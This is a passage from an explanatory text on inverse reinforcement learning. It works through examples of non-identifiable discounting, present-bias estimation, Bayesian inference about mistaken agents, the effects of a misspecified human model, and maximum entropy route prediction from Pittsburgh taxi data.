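Suppose action A pays 0 now and 10 at the next step, while action B pays 6 now. An agent that gives the next step a weight of 0.5 values A at 5 and B at 6, so it prefers B. If A instead paid 5 now and 0 at the next step, the agent would value both actions exactly as before. No observation of this choice can distinguish the two rewards, even if the observer knows that the weight is 0.5. Now use each reward to work out what an agent with a weight of 0.9 would do:

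| | Value of A at weight 0.5 | Value of A at weight 0.9 | Value of B | Choice at 0.5 | Choice at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0 now, 10 next | 5 | 9 | 6 | B | A |
| A pays 5 now, 0 next | 5 | 5 | 6 | B | B |

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 8 shows that this problem can arise with any two discount functions that differ somewhere within the longest possible episode. For any such pair, there is an environment in which every reward can be changed so that behaviour stays the same under the first function but differs under the second. Their proof uses a fork where one action ends the episode and the other leads down a long corridor. Let d₁(t) be the first function's weight at a step t where the two functions differ. Adding x to the reward for ending the episode and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps down the corridor raises the value of both options by x under the first function, so the agent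 behaves the same. Under the second function, the two values change by different amounts.

Theorem 8 guarantees only that at least one such environment exists, and that environment might be unusual. Theorem 9 covers nearly every episodic environment, but requires the two discount functions to differ in the weight they give to the next step. It also requires the environment to have at least one state that the agent can make more or less likely through its actions. The proof adds x to the reward for entering such a state and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for leaving it.

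The altered gym rewards are an example with x = 20. Under the original rewards, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 would buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. Under the altered rewards, the same plan is worth 19 − 50.4 + 24.3 = −7.1, and buying the membership then going home is worth −17, so the agent wouldn't buy.

The problem arises because an observer can't tell a small reward now from a larger one later, and a different discount function changes how the two compare. Hyperbolic discounting isn't the cause, since both theorems also apply to two exponential agents with different values of γ. The example with actions A and B also needs only two weights for the next step.

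The theorems prove that a rival reward exists, but they don't prove that an IRL program will output it. The altered gym rewards are bizarre, and a program biased toward simple rewards, or a Bayesian one with a sensible prior, might never output them. Some rival rewards are quite plausible, though.

### Helping someone without copying their impatience

A program that learns what someone wants in order to help them would ideally not copy their impatience. Theorems 8 and 9 show that the obvious way to avoid this is unreliable: inferring the reward using a realistic model of how people discount, then planning with that reward and a more patient discount function.

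Suppose a scheduling app observes a naive gym member who usually buys memberships but seldom exercises. She may have the original reward, in which exercise is worth −16 at the time and brings a benefit of 30 later. Or she may enjoy owning a membership (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get nothing from it later. Under both rewards, buying seems worth 1 more than going home, and exercising seems worth 1 less than going home, so both predict the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, however, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The app should therefore book her some sessions only if the first reward is right.

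More observations of the same choices won't show the app which reward is right. Knowing exactly how she discounts won't either, because the second reward has no delayed benefits and so fits her choices under any discount function. The app needs information about when the rewards arrive. It could ask her, or it could offer her a new choice. For example, before she buys, it could offer her a binding appointment to exercise. Under the first reward, the appointment is worth −8 + 10 = 2 to her at that point, so she would probably accept. Under the second, it is worth −0.5, so she would be more likely to refuse.

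Before buying the membership, the member wants to exercise, but once she is at the gym she wants to go home. Even an app that had the correct reward function would have to choose which preference to favour. Planning with a patient discount function favours the earlier one, but her choices alone don't show that it should take priority.

### Recovering β and δ from three weeks of choices

Economists usually model these reversals as present bias, in which the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ applies to every step of delay, while β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.75 and δ = 2/3, the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the same as in the gym example.

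As with γ, choices and an anchor aren't enough to identify β and δ. Abbring and colleagues show that for every pair of β and δ, exactly one set of rewards fits the choices perfectly, so they use exclusion restrictions to identify the two factors first.

In a three-week example, a sophisticated gym member with β = 0.75, δ = 2/3 and α = 1 can exercise in weeks 1 and 2, then choose whether to run a race in week 3. Each week she is in either good or poor shape. Exercising raises her chance of being in good shape the next week from 0.7 to 0.9 if she is in good shape now, and from 0.1 to 0.7 if she is in poor shape. Exercise has the same reward, −1, in either condition, which is the exclusion restriction. The race is worth 4 to her in good shape and 0 in poor shape. Doing nothing is the anchor, with a reward of 0.

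| | Good shape | Poor shape |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises in week 1 | 28.7% | 32.7% |
| Exercises in week 2 | 33.9% | 49.9% |
| Runs the race in week 3 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

The observer sees only these percentages and the dynamics. In week 2, only the race lies ahead, and its weight is βδ. How often she runs it shows that being in good shape in week 3 is worth 3.325 more than being in poor shape. Exercise raises the chance of being in good shape by 0.6 if she is in poor shape and by 0.2 if she is in good shape, a difference of 0.4. Her log-odds of exercising are 0.665 higher in poor shape, so

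βδ = 0.665 / (0.4 × 3.325) = 0.50

Further exclusion restrictions for week 2 would only give βδ again. To separate β from δ, the observer needs week 1, when the log-odds are 0.185 higher in poor shape. Dividing by 0.4 × 0.50 shows that in week 1 she values being in good shape in week 2 at 0.924, before discounting. This value depends on β and δ separately:

0.924 = −0.278 + 3.325 × [0.6βδ + 0.368(δ − βδ)]

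- −0.278 is the difference between good and poor shape in what she gains from being free to choose in week 2, calculated from how often she exercises then.
- 0.6 is how much more likely she is to be in good shape for the race if she starts week 2 in good shape and then does nothing.
- 0.368 is the same difference given how often she really exercises in week 2.
- δ − βδ is the disagreement between her two selves. Relative to week 2, she gives the race a weight of δ when she looks ahead from week 1, but only βδ once week 2 arrives.

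With βδ = 0.50, the solution is δ = 0.67, so β = 0.75. The calculation assumes she is sophisticated, because it uses her actual choices in week 2 as the forecast she made in week 1. A naive member would make a different forecast, which the observer couldn't see.

This example has a single solution. Abbring and colleagues show that, more generally, two exclusion restrictions leave only finitely many pairs of β and δ, except in special cases, such as when the two restrictions repeat the same information. If the problem has no final period, the number of pairs is at most the square of the number of states.

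In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate separately. An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 and the same rewards would behave exactly like this member in weeks 2 and 3. In week 1, it would exercise 28.3% of the time when in good shape and 31.3% when in poor shape, compared with the member's 28.7% and 32.7%. Even if the observer knew the later choices exactly, they would need more than 20,000 members in each condition to detect the difference reliably.

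Abbring and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with six states, three periods and a million agents, where β was 0.8 and δ was 0.5. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities, but its estimates from 100 simulated samples were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.4. It therefore estimated the product fairly precisely, but not β and δ separately. When they fitted an exponential model to the same kind of data, they got a discount factor of 0.40.

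Knowing the product βδ is enough to predict what the person in the original gym example does once she has bought the membership, but not to advise her. An adviser who wanted to remove her present bias would set β to 1 and keep her δ. But if βδ is 0.5, δ could be 0.5, 2/3 or nearly 1. Exercising would then be worth −1, +4 or nearly +14, so the adviser wouldn't know whether to recommend it.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the stronger assumptions that rewards stay the same over time and that the decision problem has a final period. As that period approaches, a sophisticated agent's choices change only because its prospects do. If some pairs of actions also have equal rewards, the changes in its choices determine β, δ and the rewards uniquely. Tsubota reports that the paper's estimator performed well in simulations.

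Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly, by checking whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices. In the original gym example, a sophisticated agent that hadn't yet joined would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced it to exercise, because the full plan is worth 1 and its alternative is to stay at home. Naive, resolute and exponential agents wouldn't pay, since they expect to follow their plans anyway. Willingness to pay would therefore be evidence of sophisticated present bias, but refusal wouldn't rule out naive present bias.

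### Fang and Wang's study of mammography

Having a mammogram, like going to the gym, brings inconvenience first and the benefit later. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied why many women don't have mammograms. They allowed for partial naivety by adding a third factor, the β that a woman expects her future selves to have. It equals her true β if she is sophisticated and 1 if she is completely naive. They found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

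They also claimed to prove that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost all data sets such women could generate identify all three factors and the rewards. Other economists often cited the paper for this result. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the claim is "void" and its proof incorrect.

Fang and Wang's proof relies on a theorem that has no bearing on how many solutions there are for data generated by the model. The theorem, from differential topology, implies that under certain conditions a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for almost any data. The true values must be a solution, since they generated the data, and Fang and Wang concluded that they must be the only one. But "almost any" leaves out a negligibly small set of possible data sets, and all the data that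 the model can generate lie in that set.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate the gap with a model that has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three measurements, each equal to a₁ + a₂. Three arbitrary numbers are almost never equal, so almost no data fit the model. But when the data come from the model, the three measurements are equal and determine only the sum. Extra exclusion restrictions in week 2 of the gym example have the same weakness, since each one only gives βδ again.

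This criticism doesn't show that Fang and Wang's findings about mammography are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may well be identified, but their own method doesn't extend to people who are partly naive. They cite a proof by Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues, who studied demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. The proof covers partial naivety in a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions. Abbring and Daljord describe identification as an open question for Fang and Wang's model, which has no final period. Without a proof, it isn't clear how much the estimates of present bias and naivety reflect the women's choices and how much they reflect the model's other assumptions.

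## A doughnut shop and the difference between preference and mistake

Alice sets out for lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She ignores the nearer branch and takes the shortest route towards the café, but turns off just before she gets there and eats at the farther branch. Her route is hard to explain by a simple preference for either place, because she could have had a doughnut sooner and could have reached the café by walking a little further.

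Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this walk to show how mistakes complicate IRL. Alice may be a naive hyperbolic discounter who set out for the café and gave in to temptation. Or she may prefer doughnuts and may not have known that the nearer branch was open. Anyone choosing a restaurant for her would need to know which explanation is right.

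### Eight versions of Alice

Evans and colleagues use *Bayesian IRL*, which gives every possible explanation a probability instead of looking for a single best reward. It has five steps:

1. List the possible agents. Here, each is a combination of rewards for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), a discount rate k and a temperature.
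2. Give each agent a *prior*, its probability before anyone has observed Alice. Evans and colleagues set a range for each component, treat all values in it as equally likely, and assume that the components are independent.
3. For each agent, solve the forward problem and calculate the probability that it would take the observed steps. This is the likelihood.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the *joint posterior*, the probability of each complete explanation.
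5. To answer a question about one component, such as whether Alice prefers the café, add up the probabilities of all the agents that share an answer.

Suppose the nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps from Alice's start. The café is 8 steps away by another route, which after 5 steps passes a turning one step from the other doughnut shop. A doughnut is worth 36 to her, and the café is worth either 63 or 18. She discounts either exponentially with γ = 0.9, or hyperbolically with k = 1 and without foreseeing her own change of mind. Before the walk, the observer thinks the two preferences are equally likely, as are the two kinds of discounting, and that there is a 90% chance she knows the nearer shop is open. To keep the calculations short, α is 1 and she doesn't allow for random slips when she plans.

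One hypothesis is that Alice prefers the café, discounts hyperbolically and knows about both shops. At the start, the café is then worth 63/9 = 7 to her and the nearer doughnut 36/6 = 6, so she heads for the café 73% of the time. At the turning, a doughnut is worth 36/2 = 18 and the café 63/4 = 15.75, so she turns off 90% of the time. The likelihood of her heading for the café and then turning off for a doughnut is 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66.

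| Prefers | Discounting | Knows nearer shop is open | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Hyperbolic | Yes | 22.5% | 0.66 | 48% |
| Café | Hyperbolic | No | 2.5% | 0.90 | 7% |
| Café | Exponential | Yes | 22.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Café | Exponential | No | 2.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Doughnuts | Hyperbolic | Yes | 22.5% | 0.30 | 21% |
| Doughnuts | Hyperbolic | No | 2.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
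| Doughnuts | Exponential | Yes | 22.5% | 0.11 | 8% |
| Doughnuts | Exponential | No | 2.5% | 1.00 | 8% |

The observer now thinks there is a 55% chance that Alice prefers the café, even though she ate a doughnut. An observer who had ruled out hyperbolic discounting would be almost certain that she prefers doughnuts.

Evidence about one component also changes the conclusions about the others. The probability that Alice prefers the café rises to 62% if she mentions that she knew the nearer shop was open, and falls to 31% if she says she didn't know.

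### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues couldn't check what Alice really wanted, because they had made her up. Instead, they compared their model's inferences with people's.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew about all the restaurants, and they saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. One group then saw Alice's walk, and the other saw a walk by Beth, who reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop. Each group rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Alice's group gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation. Beth's group gave it to avoiding temptation, which is how a sophisticated agent would behave.

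In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know what the walker believed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, this time with a closed noodle shop in the neighbourhood. For each walk, the model's three leading explanations were the same as the participants'. Both ranked false beliefs (Beth went for noodles and found the shop shut) and simple preferences (Alice likes the second doughnut shop better) above temptation. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if she likes the café more than doughnuts but not too much more, so few possible rewards fit that explanation.

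The third experiment showed 50 people three walks by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. With only 50 people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, if people assumed that others prefer whatever they choose most often, nearly everyone would have said doughnuts.

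These results show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they don't show that those inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

### Any reward fits, given the right planner

All the agents that Evans and colleagues consider are trying, with varying success, to get what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this restriction. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The observer has to infer the planner along with the reward.

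They prove that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Here are three explanations of Alice's walk:

- **Rational planner:** Alice gains 1 from each step she took and would have gained 0 from any other. She always takes the best action.
- **Anti-rational planner:** Alice loses 1 from each step she took and would have lost nothing from any other. She always takes the worst action.
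- **Indifferent planner:** Alice gains nothing from anything, and would walk this way whatever her rewards were.

The first explanation resembles the reward α log π, which also fits any behaviour by rewarding the agent for whatever it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the first explanation gives the second, and any explanation can be reversed in the same way. If Alice's behaviour fits someone who likes the café and usually chooses well, it also fits someone who hates the café and usually chooses badly.

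Watching Alice in other neighbourhoods won't help, because someone who wants the opposite of what we think, and always does the opposite of what is good for her, will behave as we expect in all of them. Amin and Singh's experiments could separate rewards by changing the maze because they assumed the agent was optimal in every maze.

We can't tell what someone wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. Each of the three explanations above consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so each is about as short as possible. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs,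 so the reversed version is almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are much longer than the three above, because they have to specify how far each choice reflects a bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it. That argument requires only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

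The result implies that a helper who makes no assumptions about the person cannot rule out doing badly. Whatever the helper does, some reward fits the person's behaviour and puts the helper short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People do judge each other's mistakes, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

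Information about how someone reaches a decision could help us infer their rewards. In one of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident. These rewards are opposites, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or his confidence. To do that, we would have to know which parts of her thinking were about each.

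### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most IRL programs assume an optimal or softmax planner. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their work on how wrong this assumption can be without causing harm. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter criterion requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

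By this standard, assuming an optimal planner is very risky, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates at least moderate errors, and the maximum causal entropy model lies in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

The observer's mistakes about what the person could have done also matter. If the noodle shop was closed but the observer thinks it was open, the observer will conclude that Beth turned it down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, this kind of error makes the best available choice look like the worst, and the program's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

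*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can cause a large error in the reward, but only in a contrived example. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In experiments with several biases, more accurate models of the person consistently led to more accurate rewards. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's, because Skalse and Abate consider only whether two rewards are equivalent, not how far apart they are.

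Checking predictions won't necessarily expose a bad model. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and takes an exam on day 100. A model in which she revises because she enjoys it gets 99 of the 100 days right. A model in which she wants to pass the exam, but which wrongly predicts two evenings off, gets only 98 right. If the exam were cancelled, the first model would do much worse, because it would still predict that she revises every evening.

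### Learning the planner from data

One reply is to learn the person's biases instead of assuming them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

They assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, so they needed a second assumption. In one version, the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. In the other, the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to fit the person.

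Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes. Some of these people were optimal, while others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind came with and without random noise, making 12 in all. The scores show how much reward someone would collect by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Average of all 12 | Naive, no noise | Naive, with noise |
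|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes a softmax planner | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Network that learns without either assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation for an optimal planner | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

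The 2.6% is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With either extra assumption, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a particular planner.

But neural networks plan imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is far larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this conclusion for simulated people who make no random errors. For those who did make random errors, the exact calculation often did far worse, scoring only 8.7% when the person was otherwise optimal.

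### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Biases can also make inference easier. If Alice discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and makes no random errors, her walk shows that the café is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as a doughnut. She would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop if the café were worth less than that, and resisted the second one if it were worth more. If an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 walked straight to the café, we could infer only that it was worth at least 1.37 times as much as a doughnut.

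Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found similar effects in simulations. In one simulation of merging into traffic, a driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves in much the same way however much they care about speed, but one who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if they care about speed enough. With four possible rewards, the seven-step driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about which was the right one, while the three-step driver's gave about half the information needed to identify it.

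They also tested several biases, including optimism and the illusion of control, in random environments with 64 possible rewards. For every bias except one based on loss aversion, at least one degree of bias made the reward easier to infer than full rationality did. Many other degrees made it harder, so the results show that irrationality can help, but not that it usually does.

This approach also assumes that the observer knows what kind of bias the person has. When the program treated biased people as softmax agents, its inferences could be worse than the prior, so it would have done better to ignore their behaviour. Knowing the exact degree of bias mattered less. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did much better than one that assumed a softmax agent.

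### False beliefs in a moon-landing game

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act sensibly given what they believe, but may be wrong about the dynamics. Its method uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to estimate their beliefs about the dynamics, choosing the beliefs that make those actions most likely under the soft Bellman equation. It can then use those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

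One task isn't enough, because the person might believe that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, assume that the beliefs resemble the real dynamics, or both. In a simulated grid world, their method recovered accurate rewards from a misinformed agent. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL did not, and a method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did only somewhat better than choosing at random.

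They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. The belief that best explained their actions was that the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this belief to work out where a player was trying to go, then had the computer choose the action that would really take the spacecraft there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

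This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found the players' real beliefs. The help also slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed.

### A doughnut and a kale smoothie

In *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019), Alexander Peysakhovich models temptation as a conflict between two systems with different rewards. A dieter can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. The impulsive system 1 gains 1 from the doughnut and 0 from the smoothie. The deliberate system 2 loses 1 from the doughnut and gains 1 from the smoothie. System 2 makes the decision, but overruling system 1 takes effort, with a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that system 1 gives up.

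If the snack is for now, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, each system discounts it, with γ = 0.99 for system 2 and 0.6 for system 1. This makes the doughnut much less tempting, and the dieter chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

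Peysakhovich then placed both snacks in a grid world and raised ψ to 5. Agents that started close to the doughnut ate it, while others detoured around it to reach the smoothie. Ordinary IRL inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the true discount factors. A program relying on this inference would offer a doughnut to someone whose system 2 would rather have nothing. IRL with the correct two-system model attributed the liking for doughnuts to system 1 alone.

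System 1 can be naive, expecting to get its way later, or sophisticated, expecting system 2 to interfere. A program that assumed system 1 was naive when it was sophisticated got the preferences wrong, but one that made the opposite mistake still ranked them correctly.

The approach assumes that a person's system 2 preferences are their real preferences. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it determines which of the gym member's conflicting preferences to favour.

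### Learning from people who all make mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the observer knows a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, and does not model the mistakes themselves. The observer rules out every reward under which any person would have fallen short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest.

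A tight enough limit excludes the anti-rational planner, because someone who always chose the worst action would fall far short. It still allows a reward that is the same everywhere, because no action is a mistake under such a reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward that most clearly separates the people observed from a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random.

A test of this idea used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each simulated person knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. None of them was close to optimal, but together the 20 people knew every portal. The score was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best result under the inferred reward, so lower is better. It fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20, while the score for maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

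In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained on all their attempts scored fully correct answers above near misses 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The limits are hard to find because they must be loose enough to include the true reward without leaving too many others. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking the results. Behaviour alone can't determine the limits, because how far someone falls short depends on the reward the observer is trying to find.

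## Predicting drivers' routes to new destinations

When a driver sets off for an address she has never visited, the roads are the same as before, and she probably still dislikes the same things about them. This is about the mildest change an IRL model can face, but a program that copies past behaviour handles it badly. Such a program has to learn what drivers do at each junction for each destination, and most of those combinations never appear in its data. An IRL model learns what drivers gain or lose on each kind of road, so it can plan a route to any destination.

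### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which can copy an expert without finding the expert's reward, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. If w is the list of unknown weights, the value of a policy is

value = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy collects on average, with later amounts discounted by γ. If the program's list is the same as the expert's, its value is the same too, whatever the weights are. This is *feature matching*. Abbeel and Ng also show that a small mismatch does little harm. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1 and the two lists are within a distance ε of each other, the values differ by at most ε.

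Their algorithm looks for the reward weights that maximize the expert's lead over the best policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. When no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε, some random mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's features to within ε. In a driving simulator, the algorithm copied five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible.

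A model can match the totals without driving the same routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of someone who drives 136.3 miles on the interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one and driving in circles on that one. The guarantee also covers only the trips whose features the program has matched. To predict a trip to a new destination, the program needs weights that still apply there.

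### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different sets of route probabilities produce the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the set with the highest entropy, which favours particular routes no more than the features require. It has the form

P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes to the destination. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same place, a softmax agent with α = 1 and γ = 1 chooses routes with these same probabilities.

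Suppose there are three routes from A to B, and we have watched ten trips. Two of the routes share a one-mile road from A to a junction, C.

| Route | Miles | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Through C, then the main street | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Through C, then back streets | 3 | 3 | 1 |

We start by guessing that each mile has a reward of −1 and each turn has a reward of 0.

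1. **Backward pass.** Start at the destination, where V(B) = 0, and work back. Both ways on from C are two miles long, so V(C) = log(e⁻² + e⁻²) = −1.31. At A, driving to C is worth −1 − 1.31 = −2.31 and the ring road is worth −4. The softmax formula therefore sends 84% of drivers to C.
2. **Forward pass.** Start at A and follow these probabilities to B. The model predicts that 16% of drivers take the ring road, 42% the main street and 42% the back streets. On average they drive 3.16 miles and make 1.69 turns.
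3. **Gradient.** Subtract these expected counts from the observed ones, which are 3.5 miles and 0.7 turns. The result is +0.34 for miles and −0.99 for turns.
4. **Update.** Move each weight by half its gradient, to −0.83 per mile and −0.49 per turn. The predicted shares become 34%, 48% and 18%, which are closer to the observed 50%, 40% and 10%.

Repeating these steps gives weights of −0.47 per mile and −0.69 per turn, which reproduce the observed shares exactly. A turn is therefore as bad as about a mile and a half of driving. If drivers going to a new destination can choose between five miles without turns and three miles with two turns, the model predicts that 61% will take the longer route.

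Small steps along the gradient make the observed trips more likely. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, so small enough steps reach the best weights. The two passes also avoid listing every route, which would be impossible in a city.

The Boltzmann-rational model, which uses the plain maximum inside Q, gives different predictions. Suppose three routes have equal rewards, but one branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later. Maximum entropy IRL gives each a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the first a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, because at the first junction it compares only the best route in each direction. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this model's probabilities would differ for the return trip, although the roads are the same.

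### When the outcome depends on luck

Suppose a driver can take a safe route with a reward of −4, or a shortcut over a drawbridge with a reward of −1 if the bridge is down and −9 if it is up. The bridge is up half the time, so the shortcut's average reward is −5, and a driver who chooses by a softmax over average rewards takes it 27% of the time.

The 2008 paper's approximation for random outcomes multiplies exp(reward) for each path by the probability of the outcomes that path requires. The shortcut then has a weight of 0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5e⁻⁹ = 0.184 and the safe route has a weight of e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so the model predicts that 91% of drivers take the shortcut. It treats the driver almost as if she could choose whether the bridge was down. An observer who used this model and saw 27% of drivers take the shortcut would conclude that they disliked the bridge itself, and would assign it an extra penalty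 of 3.3.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this by measuring the entropy of each choice given only what the agent knows when making it. The backward pass averages V over the possible outcomes before comparing actions, which gives the soft Bellman equation and the correct 27%. The paper also proves that, of all predictions based on the same average features, this one has the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the two versions agree when the outcome of every action is certain, so the simpler one is adequate for most route planning.

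### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 studies used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in about three months. The road network had over 300,000 segments. In the maximum entropy paper, 22 features described each route by its turns and its mileage on roads of different types, speeds and widths. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights for all the drivers from 20% of the usable trips, then used them to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

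| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning chooses weights that make the observed routes clearly better than all others, which works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy IRL did best, but the Boltzmann-rational model, which also learns weights, was only about two percentage points behind, so most of maximum entropy IRL's advantage over predicting the fastest route came from learning weights at all.

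*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the trips. It also added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate weight for each road segment. The share of trips where the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route rose to 61%, compared with 44% when predicting the fastest route.

This study also shows why copying doesn't carry over well to new destinations. One comparison model predicted each turn from what drivers had done at the same junction on the way to the same area. When the whole city counted as one area, it was right 85.8% of the time. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into four million areas, accuracy fell to 59.3%, because the data included too few trips to each one. The IRL model used the exact destination and was right 93.2% of the time.

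### Route planning in Google Maps

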